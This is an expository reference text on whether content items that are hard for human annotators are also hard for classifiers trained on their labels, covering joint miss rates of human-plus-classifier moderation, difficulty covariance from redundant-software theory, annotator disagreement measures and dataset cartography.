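# Whether items that are hard for human annotators are also hard for classifiers trained on their labels

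## Two checks on one input and what shared difficulty does to them

Online platforms and AI companies use both classifiers and human reviewers to screen text, images and video for harmful material. A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". OpenAI, for instance, wrote in October 2025 that it combines automated systems with human review to find and block harmful material. Using both makes sense if each catches a good part of what the other misses.

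How much harmful material gets past both checks depends on which posts each one gets wrong. Developers usually train the classifier on examples labelled by people, who often follow the same guidelines as the reviewers, so the posts that confuse people may well be the ones the classifier gets wrong. If they are, the two checks together let through more harmful material than their separate error rates suggest, and with quite ordinary numbers it can be six times as much.

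### How a human judgement ends up in a classifier

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok labels short videos. A governance team writes a guideline for each kind of violation, such as clickbait or sexually suggestive content, and annotators mark each video as a violation or not. For clickbait, where the rules are fairly clear, one annotator labels each video and quality staff re-check a random sample. For sexually suggestive content, two annotators label each video independently. If they disagree, a third joins them and the majority decides. TikTok then uses the majority labels to train the models that act on live uploads.

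TikTok also trains a large model on one to five million human-labelled videos per type of violation, and uses its output to label more videos for the much smaller models that run online. A mistake that annotators make often enough can therefore pass from the large model to the small ones that check new uploads. The live system has its own review and appeal stages, where people are involved again.

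People therefore do two different jobs. A labeller works before the classifier exists, and the classifier may learn the labeller's mistakes from the training data. A live reviewer judges new inputs alongside the finished classifier, so only the reviewer is a second check in the ordinary sense. The same person may do both jobs, but the distinction matters when weighing evidence. Most data on human difficulty comes from labellers, who may have more time and context than reviewers, while the claim that "a human also looks at it" is about reviewers.

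### The joint miss rate

An item is one input to be judged, such as a post, a prompt or an image. The human difficulty of item x, written h(x), is the probability that a person drawn at random from the pool judges it wrongly. Its classifier difficulty, m(x), is the probability that a classifier produced by a given training procedure judges it wrongly. A judgment is wrong if it differs from the reference label, which is the label counted as correct and may not be the one most annotators gave.

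Now take harmful items only, in the proportions in which they actually arrive. A joint miss is a harmful item that both the person and the classifier pass as harmless. Suppose that, once the item is fixed, the person and the classifier judge it separately, so that knowing one verdict gives no further help in predicting the other. Then the chance that both miss item x is h(x)m(x). Averaging over a random harmful item X gives

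$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[h(X)\,m(X)] = E[h]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(h,m).$$

The second step follows from the definition of covariance. E[h] and E[m] are the two miss rates that a team would normally report, and their product is the joint miss rate that independence predicts. The difficulty covariance is the actual joint miss rate minus that product. It is positive when the items that people miss more than usual tend to be ones that the classifier also misses more than usual.

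Independence on each item is easy to confuse with independence across items. The derivation assumes that the two checks are independent on each single item, and it shows that they are in general dependent across items. Evidence that a company's reviewers never see the classifier's scores supports the assumption but doesn't tell us what the covariance is.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose harmful inputs fall into an easy group and a hard group, and each check is equally likely to miss any item within a given group.

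| Harmful inputs | Share | People miss | Classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.02% |

If the two checks failed independently, both would miss 6.8% × 4.9%, or 0.33%, of harmful inputs. The true figure is 2.02%, about six times as high. Out of a million harmful inputs, roughly 20,200 get past both checks rather than 3,300, and all but 180 of the 20,200 come from the hard tenth.

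With the same numbers, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful inputs overall catches only 70% of those a person has already missed, because about 74% of the missed inputs are hard. The 70% figure is the relevant one for someone who relies on the classifier as a backstop.

Suppose both miss rates stay the same, but the tenth of harmful inputs that is hard for the classifier no longer overlaps with the tenth that is hard for people. Four fifths of the harmful inputs are then easy for both, with a joint miss rate of 0.02%. A tenth are hard only for people, with a joint miss rate of 0.5% (50% × 1%), and a tenth are hard only for the classifier, with a joint miss rate of 0.8% (2% × 40%). The overall joint miss rate falls to about 0.15%, less than half of what independence predicts, because the covariance is negative.

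Between these extremes, the joint miss rate rises linearly with the overlap. If v is the share of harmful inputs that are hard for both checks, the rate is 0.33% + 0.187 × (v − 1%). At v = 1%, the overlap expected by chance if the two hard tenths are unrelated, this equals the independence figure. At v = 5%, where half of each hard tenth is shared, the rate is 1.08%, more than three times the independence figure.

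Some items are hard for only one side. Chen and colleagues gave their labelling model 16 still frames per video and no soundtrack, and found that it failed on fast movements that fell between frames and on violations that were only audible. A person watching with the sound on would have little trouble with either. But Chen and colleagues describe these cases as fairly rare, which is some reason not to expect them to produce a large negative covariance.

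*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, measures dependence as the ratio of observed to predicted joint failures, where 1 means independence. In the example, the ratio is about 6.1 when the same tenth of inputs is hard for both checks and 0.44 when they don't share a hard tenth. The ratio is useful, but it doesn't show the absolute rate of joint failures, which can be very low even when the ratio is high.

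All of this applies where either check can stop an item by itself, but many platforms work differently. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and reviewers work down from the top of the list. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores, and whether a reviewer reached the rest depended on staffing. In a queue like that, a harmful item gets through if *either* the classifier ranks it too low or the reviewer passes it, so the overall miss rate is E[h] + E[m] minus the joint miss rate. With the figures from the table, this comes to 9.7%, compared with 11.4% under independence. Shared difficulty slightly lowers the overall miss rate here because more of the two checks' failures fall on the same items. Judging a claim about two checks therefore requires knowing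 which arrangement it refers to.

How to interpret a field observation also depends on how the two checks are arranged. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that its annotators judged 2.7% of a random sample of posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe, even though Bluesky combines automated and human moderation. Harmful posts clearly do get past such a system. But the 2.7% is not a joint miss rate, because it is a share of all posts rather than of harmful ones, and a reviewer may never have looked at the posts in question.

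### One difficulty function or two

The identity comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers of safety-critical systems tried having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote or back each other up. They hoped that failure probabilities would multiply, so that two versions that each fail one time in a thousand would fail together one time in a million.

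Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this fails even when the teams never communicate. They defined a function θ(x), the proportion of all the programs that a population of programmers might write that would fail on input x. Two versions drawn independently from that population both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives

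$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

A variance is never negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together exactly that often only if θ is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, so independence would give a probability of 0.25 that both show tails, but the actual probability is 0.26.

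That gap is tiny because the difficulty hardly varies. Real failure rates tend to be much more lopsided, which makes the gap grow quickly. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up case with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. A low average miss rate is therefore no evidence of independence. If anything, it is a warning, because it often means that the failures are concentrated in a small part of the inputs.

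Two human reviewers from one pool are an example of two checks that share a single function. In the earlier example, 2.54% of harmful inputs would get past both reviewers, compared with 2.02% for a person paired with a classifier. So a classifier whose errors correlate strongly with the reviewers' may still be a better second check than another person, even though their shared blind spots are a reason to distrust the multiplied figure.

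Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This extended model fits a person and a classifier, with h and m as their difficulty functions.

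Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation from two sets of experimental programs. It was positive in John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with 27 independently written versions, and negative in the other, where the setting was rather contrived. Their own view was that no real application could at that time justify assuming a negative correlation, and that engineers have to measure the level of dependence. One reason to lean towards positive values is that, as Ghanem notes in restating the result, the covariance cannot be negative if some common property of items, such as vagueness, raises both h and m. For it to be negative, there must be enough items that are hard for one side for reasons of its own to outweigh those that are hard for both.

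The same algebra extends easily from programs to reviewers. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied it to two procedures that search one program for faults, where each "item" is a fault and a failure means missing it. Two checks that search for harmful content present formally the same problem. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote down the covariance term for a person and a machine reading mammograms.

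The function h is an average over a pool of people, and m is an average over possible training runs, so the identity describes an average pair. A particular reviewer and classifier may do better or worse. The identity also holds for a single trained classifier that always returns the same answer, in which case m(x) is 0 or 1 on each item. The covariance then applies only to that classifier and has to be measured again after retraining.

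### When the two do not judge separately

Everything so far rests on the person and the classifier judging separately once the item is fixed. Without that assumption there is an extra term. Let H and M equal 1 when the person and the classifier miss, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[h]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(h,m) + E[\mathrm{Cov}(H,M \mid X)].$$

The last term measures how much the two verdicts vary together on the same item, averaged over items. It is zero when the two checks judge each item independently.

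The obvious way to break the assumption is to show the reviewer the classifier's output, whether as a score, a highlighted passage or a position in a queue. A reviewer who sees "low risk" next to a borderline post may examine it less carefully. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. If a team measures h with the scores hidden and then deploys a screen that displays them, it has measured h under the wrong conditions, and the miss rates and covariance from the test may not hold in use.

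The assumption also fails when the item was in the training set. If an annotator mislabels a hard harmful item half the time, and a classifier has memorised that annotator's label, each is wrong with probability 50%. Both would miss the item 25% of the time if their errors were independent, but they actually both miss it 50% of the time because the classifier repeats the annotator's label. This can happen in working systems. At TikTok, labels that staff correct on appeal go back into the training data, so a reviewed video can become a training example, and copies of it may well turn up later. Researchers face the same risk because they often have annotators' labels only for the classifier's training data.

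Training on labels from the same *pool* doesn't by itself cause a problem. If labellers as a group tend to miss some type of post, the classifier's m(x) and the h(x) of reviewers from the same pool will both be high for that type. Cov(h, m) already accounts for this dependence.

### Three routes to an apparent match

If most of the items that people get wrong are also items that the classifier gets wrong, there are at least three possible explanations, with quite different implications.

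The item itself may be unclear. A post may quote a slur in order to condemn it, depend on a conversation that isn't shown, or fall under a vague part of the guideline. People and classifiers then struggle for the same reason, and would even if the classifier had never seen a human label. Tonneau and colleagues think that ambiguity at the border between hateful and merely offensive language limits what better training data and models can achieve, and they note that human annotators agree only moderately there. At TikTok, the model did badly on parts of the guideline with abstract wording, such as a definition of cleavage that depends on an "inverted V".

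Alternatively, the classifier may have learned the annotators' mistake. Suppose most annotators don't recognise a coded insult and mark posts that contain it as harmless, though the posts are clear to anyone who knows the code. The classifier trains on these wrong labels and passes new posts with the same insult. The reviewers don't know the code either, so they pass the posts too.

Majority voting offers little protection against this on hard items. If each of three annotators independently mislabels an item with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 2% that is 0.12%, so voting removes nearly all the errors on easy items. For p = 50% it is still 50%, and for p = 70% it rises to 78%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same with voting programs, where adding voters makes things worse on inputs where most of the population fails. The errors that survive the vote are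 therefore concentrated on the items that people find hard, and the classifier trains on those errors. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) provides evidence that labels matter in this way. It describes how new annotators relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers, and changed the harmful-or-safe label of 27.5% of them. Training on the new labels raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811. The improvement is real but small for so many changed labels, so classifiers evidently don't copy every error in their training data.

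The match may also be an artefact of errors in the reference labels. If a harmless post is labelled "harmful", a person and a classifier who both pass it are right, but their decisions are counted as a joint miss. The opposite error hides joint misses, because a harmful post labelled "harmless" is left out of the count. Using the majority label both to train the classifier and to score it and the person makes this problem worse, and can create a match where none exists.

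Annotators and the classifier really do both get an item wrong when the item is unclear or when the classifier has learned a mistake from the labels, but new labels can be expected to help only with the learned mistake. If the answer key is wrong, the two may not share a weakness. A single correlation between human and classifier errors looks much the same in all three cases, so the rest of this reference covers how to tell them apart, starting with how to measure h(x).

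## Measuring how hard an item is for annotators

Nobody can observe the human difficulty h(x) directly, because it is a probability over a pool of people. A dataset usually has only a few labels per item, often three or five, and sometimes a record of how long each person took. Several measures estimate difficulty from these data, and they differ mainly in whether they require the right answer.

### Disagreement, error and time

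Disagreement is the spread of annotators' labels on one item, and it needs no right answer. If a share p_k of the annotators chose label k, the minority share is the fraction who did not choose the most common label, and the entropy, in bits, takes the whole distribution into account:

$$d = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

Minority share (the fraction of annotators who did not choose the most common label) and entropy are both zero when all annotators agree. With two labels, they always rank items in the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters. With three labels, the rankings can differ. For example, a 50/50/0 split has a larger minority share than a 60/20/20 split (0.5 against 0.4) but a lower entropy (1 bit against 1.37).

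The error rate against a reference label is the share of annotators whose label differs from the one counted as correct. It estimates h(x) itself, but it requires a reference label produced separately. If the reference is the majority label of the same five people, the error rate equals the minority share.

| Measure | Labels split 4 to 1 | Labels split 3 to 2 | All five wrong in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
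| Minority share | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.72 bits | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |
| Error against a reference label | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 1 |

Each split in annotators' labels is consistent with two error rates, because the majority may be right or wrong. With two labels, the minority share over the whole pool is the smaller of h(x) and 1 − h(x), so it is the same for an item that 10% of people get wrong as for one that 90% get wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that annotation teams often treat agreement as a proxy for truth anyway, because they can compute it for any task where several people label each item.

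Response time can also indicate how hard an item is. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, used response times from 2,100 decisions about whether a student's explanation met a marking criterion, each made by three experts. The median time was 4.1 seconds, but the longest was over 24 hours, and some annotators typically took more than twice as long as others. Burleigh therefore capped each person's times at their own 95th percentile, rescaled them to that person's average and spread, and took the median of the three experts' times for each decision. After these adjustments, decisions that split the experts took 0.93 standard deviations longer than unanimous ones, though the correlation between time and disagreement was only 0.32. Response time can also separate items within the 90% of decisions that were unanimous, which a measure of disagreement would score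 identically. However, it does not reliably show whether an answer is correct.

### What five labels can hide

If 70% of the pool would call an item harmful and 30% would call it harmless, five people drawn at random all give the same label with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%. When they do, the item looks perfectly easy. The probability of a unanimous label is 37% with three people and drops below 3% with ten. The majority of five also chooses "harmless", the label most of the pool would reject, about 16% of the time.

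The standard error of an observed share is √(p(1−p)/n). For this item it is 0.20 with five labels, 0.10 with twenty and 0.05 with a hundred.

Disagreement computed from few labels is also too low on average. An evenly split pool has a minority share of 0.5, but the minority share among five labels can't exceed 0.4 and averages 0.31. For the 70/30 item, the minority share averages 0.25 instead of 0.3, and the entropy averages 0.71 bits instead of 0.88. The error rate against a separate reference label is just as noisy but doesn't have this bias. Noise in either measure weakens any correlation with classifier difficulty, so later sections correct for reliability and pool many people's answers across items.

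Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each item in their dataset, ChaosNLI. In natural language inference, a person reads a context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The main part of ChaosNLI covers 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, two standard datasets. The researchers picked items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. To keep out careless workers, they used an entry test, which about 40% of candidates failed, and hidden check items throughout.

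Nie and colleagues relabeled SNLI and MNLI items chosen because annotator agreement was weak. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Those changes affect 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI set. The true shares could be higher, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel the remaining items.

A 3 to 2 split among five annotators reveals little, as two items that both split that way show. In one, the context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called the statement definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". The other item, about a person gliding with a parachute, split the new annotators 50 to 50. Sampling luck may not explain all of the changes, because the new annotators were also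 screened and instructed differently.

Five labels give some indication of how much annotators agree on an item. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which the original five had all agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. Even 100 labels don't always establish a stable majority. When a second group of 100 people labelled 200 SNLI and 200 MNLI items from ChaosNLI, their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items but only 86% of the MNLI items. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the split, but when annotators are almost evenly divided, which label wins the majority is still close to random.

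### Why annotators disagree

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes errors, such as lapses of attention, from variation in which more than one label is defensible. The cause of a disagreement affects whether a classifier is likely to have trouble with the item too. A classifier is likely to fail on a sentence with two readings, but there is no particular reason to expect it to fail on an item where an annotator misclicked.

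Slips can produce a lot of apparent disagreement. *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022) describes a collection of texts in which players of an online game decided what each phrase referred to, with about 20 judgments per phrase. About 64% of phrases drew more than one interpretation, but real linguistic ambiguity accounted for disagreement on only about 10%. If each player slipped at random 5% of the time, at least one of 20 judgments would be wrong on 64% of phrases, even if every phrase were clear. Whether an item drew any disagreement is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, and it gets worse with more annotators.

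Missing context is another cause. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert who labelled TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants noted that, without seeing the video, nobody could tell whether some terse comments referred to immigrants. Items like these may be hard for a labeller but easy for a live reviewer who has the video on screen, in which case h(x) measured on labellers would be too high for reviewers.

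More context doesn't always reduce disagreement, however. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, had people judge inferences after seeing single words, whole sentences or a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with the amount of context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Part of the rise may be because longer texts are more tiring to judge, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result as exploratory.

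Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's main experiment tested whether disagreement is just noise around one right answer. They asked 50 people per item to place a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", and kept 496 items after removing unreliable raters. If people differ only by noise, their ratings should form a single hump. For each item, the researchers fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several, then checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. Most items had a single consensus. But on 20% of items, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the mixture's weight, and the mixtures generally predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as the single curve. On those items, an average or a majority label describes only one of two groups.

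A second cluster may reflect an ambiguous sentence or people who apply different standards. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes asking the same annotators again later. If they disagree with one another but each repeats their earlier answer, they probably apply different standards. If they also change their own answers, it is more likely that the item is ambiguous or that they weren't paying attention. Few language-processing papers report such a check.

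Some evidence suggests that slips are not the main cause of disagreement about toxic language. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, where annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their label. Pairs of annotators who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as pairs who chose the same label (0.586 against 0.568, where 1 is a perfect match). They evidently read the same words and judged them differently, although two people can notice the same coded term when only one knows what it means. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label nearly 3,000 Reddit comments with the surrounding thread in view. They also found that apparent disagreements were often defensible alternative readings.

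### Separating errors from legitimate variation

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to separate annotation errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the pairs, including their own, with the annotators' names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still judged that their own explanation made sense.

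Before this second round, the items had 878 distinct labels, or 1.76 per item. Removing the labels that annotators rejected when judging their own work left 749, so about 15% of the labels were errors by this definition. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but some of that rise is automatic, since this step removes what the others reject. Even then, an average of 1.28 labels per item remained. Both errors and legitimate variation were common, at least on items that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

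Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether rare labels tend to be errors. When they ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. The annotators who had chosen the other 58 later defended them. When the ranking used counts from the 100 ChaosNLI workers instead, 35 of the top 100 were errors.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to estimate how much labelling error comes from the item, the annotator and the occasion. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, items varied most, with a standard deviation in log-odds of 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. When they instead counted the labels that annotators later rejected themselves, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 between items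 and rose to 1.19 between annotators, though the 1.19 is a rough estimate because there were only four annotators. Some of an item's apparent difficulty comes from using the consensus as the reference, because more annotators must depart from the consensus when opinion is divided.

### When everyone is wrong together

Annotators who review their own labels won't find mistakes they still believe are correct, and measuring disagreement won't reveal mistakes that all annotators share. If the whole pool labels a harmful post as harmless, h(x) is 1, its maximum, but the minority share and the entropy are both zero, no matter how many annotators from that pool label the post.

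In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the expert who labelled TikTok comments agreed with the crowd's majority label on 96.3% of comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% of those where it was split. Unanimity was therefore a fairly good sign that the expert would agree with the crowd, although 3 of their 14 disagreements were on unanimous comments. These figures come from only one expert, and they could be quite different for another task or pool of annotators.

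Two groups of annotators can also reach opposite conclusions even when each group agrees internally. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on errors in chatbots' medical answers, first-pass annotators mostly agreed that there was no error, while medical experts and fact checkers mostly agreed that there was one. The comparison exaggerates the contrast because the experts and fact checkers saw only passages already suspected of containing errors.

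*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of measure directly. Lay workers marked the passages in medical abstracts that described patients, treatments and outcomes, and the study scored difficulty by how far their marks departed from a reference. The correlation between these scores and agreement among the workers was only 0.30 to 0.34. The reference for this comparison was a trained model's output, which probably weakened the correlation, but some passages that every worker missed were truly difficult, even though the workers agreed on them.

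Using the minority share in place of h(x) can make an estimate of missed harmful posts much too low. Suppose annotators miss 2% of the easiest 90% of harmful posts, half of another 7%, and all of the last 3%, which use a coded insult that nobody in the pool knows. They miss 8.3% of harmful posts overall, but the minority share gives an estimate of 5.3%. If a classifier trained on their labels misses 1%, 40% and 100% of the three groups, 4.4% of harmful posts get past both the annotators and the classifier, but the estimate from the minority share is 1.4%.

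Finding posts that every annotator mislabels requires reference labels from people with relevant knowledge the annotators lack, on a random sample that includes unanimous items. The sample has to be large. If a specialist checks 300 posts that every annotator called harmless and finds no mistakes, up to about 1% of all posts with that unanimous label could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. On a platform where 3% of all posts are harmful, every annotator could be missing nearly a third of the harmful ones.

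## Measuring how hard an item is for a classifier

Classifier difficulty m(x) is a probability over training runs, much as h(x) is a probability over people. A team can estimate it directly by training the classifier many times without item x in the training data and counting how often it gets x wrong. Training a large model dozens of times takes a lot of compute, so researchers often instead use a measure they can calculate from a single run.

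Some measures of difficulty compare the classifier's output with a label. Others use only the classifier's confidence, so they need no label. Classifiers are sometimes confident and wrong, so an item can be hard by the first kind of measure and easy by the second.

### Dataset cartography

Training usually takes a classifier through the whole training set several times, and each pass is an epoch. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability p_e that the classifier gave to each item's training label at the end of each epoch e. After E epochs, they took the mean and the standard deviation:

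$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}.$$

The mean is the item's gold-label confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability. ("Gold label" is the usual name for the label in the dataset, whether or not it is right.)

Suppose three posts all have the training label "harmful". One is an open threat, one is a sarcastic remark, and one is a pasta recipe that an annotator labelled by mistake. Over five epochs, the classifier's probability for "harmful" might develop like this:

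| Post | Probability after each epoch | Gold-label confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy-to-learn |
| Sarcastic remark | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.21 | Ambiguous |
| Recipe | 0.05, 0.04, 0.08, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Hard-to-learn |

Swayamdipta and colleagues plotted each item on what they called a data map, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Items at the top left are called easy-to-learn, items at the bottom left hard-to-learn, and items on the right ambiguous. "Ambiguous" describes the classifier's behaviour, so a person may still find the item clear.

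The points tend to form an arch that bulges to the right, partly because probabilities with mean μ̂ can't have a standard deviation above √(μ̂(1−μ̂)). That limit is 0.50 for the sarcastic remark and 0.24 for the recipe, so high variability is possible only near the middle of the confidence scale.

The regions have no natural cut-offs. For some of their experiments, Swayamdipta and colleagues classed the third of items with the highest variability as ambiguous. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, instead classed every item above the median variability as ambiguous, which makes half of any dataset ambiguous by definition. The share of "hard-to-learn" items can therefore be compared between studies only if they used the same cut-offs.

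### What low confidence means

In the example, the classifier is right about the recipe and the label is wrong. If the post had been a coded insult that the classifier failed to recognise, the classifier would have been wrong, but the five probabilities could have been the same, so we can't distinguish these cases by gold-label confidence. With two labels, correcting the recipe's label to "harmless" raises its confidence from 0.06 to 0.94 without changing the classifier's output.

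Swayamdipta and colleagues tested how often low confidence indicates a bad label. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the reader fills a blank with one of two options. They then flipped the labels of 1% of the training items and retrained the model. They chose these items from the easy-to-learn region, where few were likely to be mislabelled already. After retraining, the flipped items had much lower confidence, and some had higher variability. A simple rule based on confidence alone separated flipped from unflipped items perfectly on a balanced test set, while the same kind of rule based on variability alone reached an F1 score of only 70%.

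The researchers next applied the confidence rule to the original labels. It flagged only 31 items in WinoGrande but about 15,000 of roughly 500,000 in SNLI. Two authors then relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged items without seeing the existing labels or knowing which items the rule had flagged. In WinoGrande, they judged 67% of the flagged items mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

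Low confidence is thus a strong sign that an item is mislabelled or ambiguous, but most such items may be unflagged. If the SNLI rates held for the whole dataset, about 11,000 of the flagged items would be mislabelled or ambiguous, along with about 19,000 of the unflagged ones. In WinoGrande, the rule would have found about 20 of more than 5,000 such items. These totals are rough because the samples were small. Between a quarter and a third of the flagged items were clear and correctly labelled, so the classifier was failing on those.

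The flipped labels were also unusually easy errors to find, because each was an isolated mistake among thousands of similar items with correct labels. When annotators repeatedly make the same mistake, the classifier learns it and gives the wrong labels *high* confidence.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter" and "memo". Volunteers spent about two years checking every label and found about 10.5% of them faulty. The faults often ran in one direction. For example, 84% of the "letters" that received a new label were really memos. Larson and Leach argue that methods which judge a label by the predictions of a model trained on those same labels work only if errors are rare, and gold-label confidence is such a method.

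### How confidence relates to human agreement

SNLI's development set, which researchers normally use for checking models, has five human labels per item. Swayamdipta and colleagues added it to the training data, drew a data map for it, and coloured the map by human agreement. They measured agreement by checking whether each annotator's label matched the majority of the other four, then averaging over the five annotators.

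Annotators mostly agreed on items with high gold-label confidence and often disagreed on items with low confidence. Among items with the same confidence, variability was little help in predicting agreement. Gold-label confidence is therefore more useful than variability for a comparison with human difficulty, even though high-variability items are the ones called "ambiguous". The classifier saw only the majority label, so it had no direct information about how divided the annotators were. But confidence and agreement are both calculated from the majority label, which can by itself produce part of such a relationship, as the next section explains.

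### From training items to new inputs

A data map describes items that the classifier trained on, but m(x) matters mostly for posts it has never seen. A large model can also memorise a wrong label. Suppose the probability it gives to a post's wrong label is 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.98 over five epochs. The post's confidence is 0.49 and its variability is 0.39, so it counts as ambiguous. After five more epochs at 0.99, its confidence rises to 0.74. The number of epochs thus affects how hard an item appears. Shevchenko and Bruches list this inflated confidence as a drawback of the method.

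One remedy is cross-validation. The team splits the data into, say, four parts, trains on three, scores the items in the fourth, and repeats this until every item has a score. Another remedy is to set some labelled items aside and record the classifier's probabilities for them after every epoch, which gives a data map of unseen items.

A comparison by Swayamdipta and colleagues suggests that an item's measured difficulty depends on how it is computed. They calculated confidence and variability for WinoGrande's development items in two ways. First, they trained a model on the items and tracked its predictions across epochs. Second, they used a model that had never seen the items and scored each one repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The correlation between the two versions was about 0.45 for confidence and 0.39 for variability. Because the methods differed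 both in whether the model had seen the items and in whether they used epochs or dropout, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from having seen the items.

Random variation in training matters less. Across five runs that differed only in their random starting point, the average correlation between runs was at least 0.75 for both measures on WinoGrande. If the noise in each run is independent and the between-run correlation is 0.75, using a single run shrinks any correlation with human difficulty to about 87% of its true size (√0.75). Averaging five runs raises the reliability to about 0.94 and the correlation to about 97% of its true size.

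Changing the model has a less predictable effect. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that weaker models produced maps of a similar shape but could place a given item in a different region. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026), most film reviews in one dataset kept roughly the same place across four models, although reviews written by a language model shifted in more model-specific ways than reviews written by people. A data map from one model is therefore a reasonable first guess for a similar model, but anyone studying a particular classifier should measure difficulty on that classifier.

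### What people use data maps for now

Most recent work uses data maps to choose training data. *Smart Cuts* (2025) removes hard-to-learn items from the training data of classifiers that look for security flaws in software. Lago and colleagues use the maps to compare text generated by language models with text written by people, and extend the formulas to tasks where each item has several labels. In *Hidden Cartographer*, Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026) adapt the formulas to language models that write whole answers. They replace p_e with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words or parts of words in the reference answer, so that answers don't look harder just because they are long. They also train a small model to predict an item's confidence and variability from the language model's internal state when it reads the question, before any expert has written an answer.

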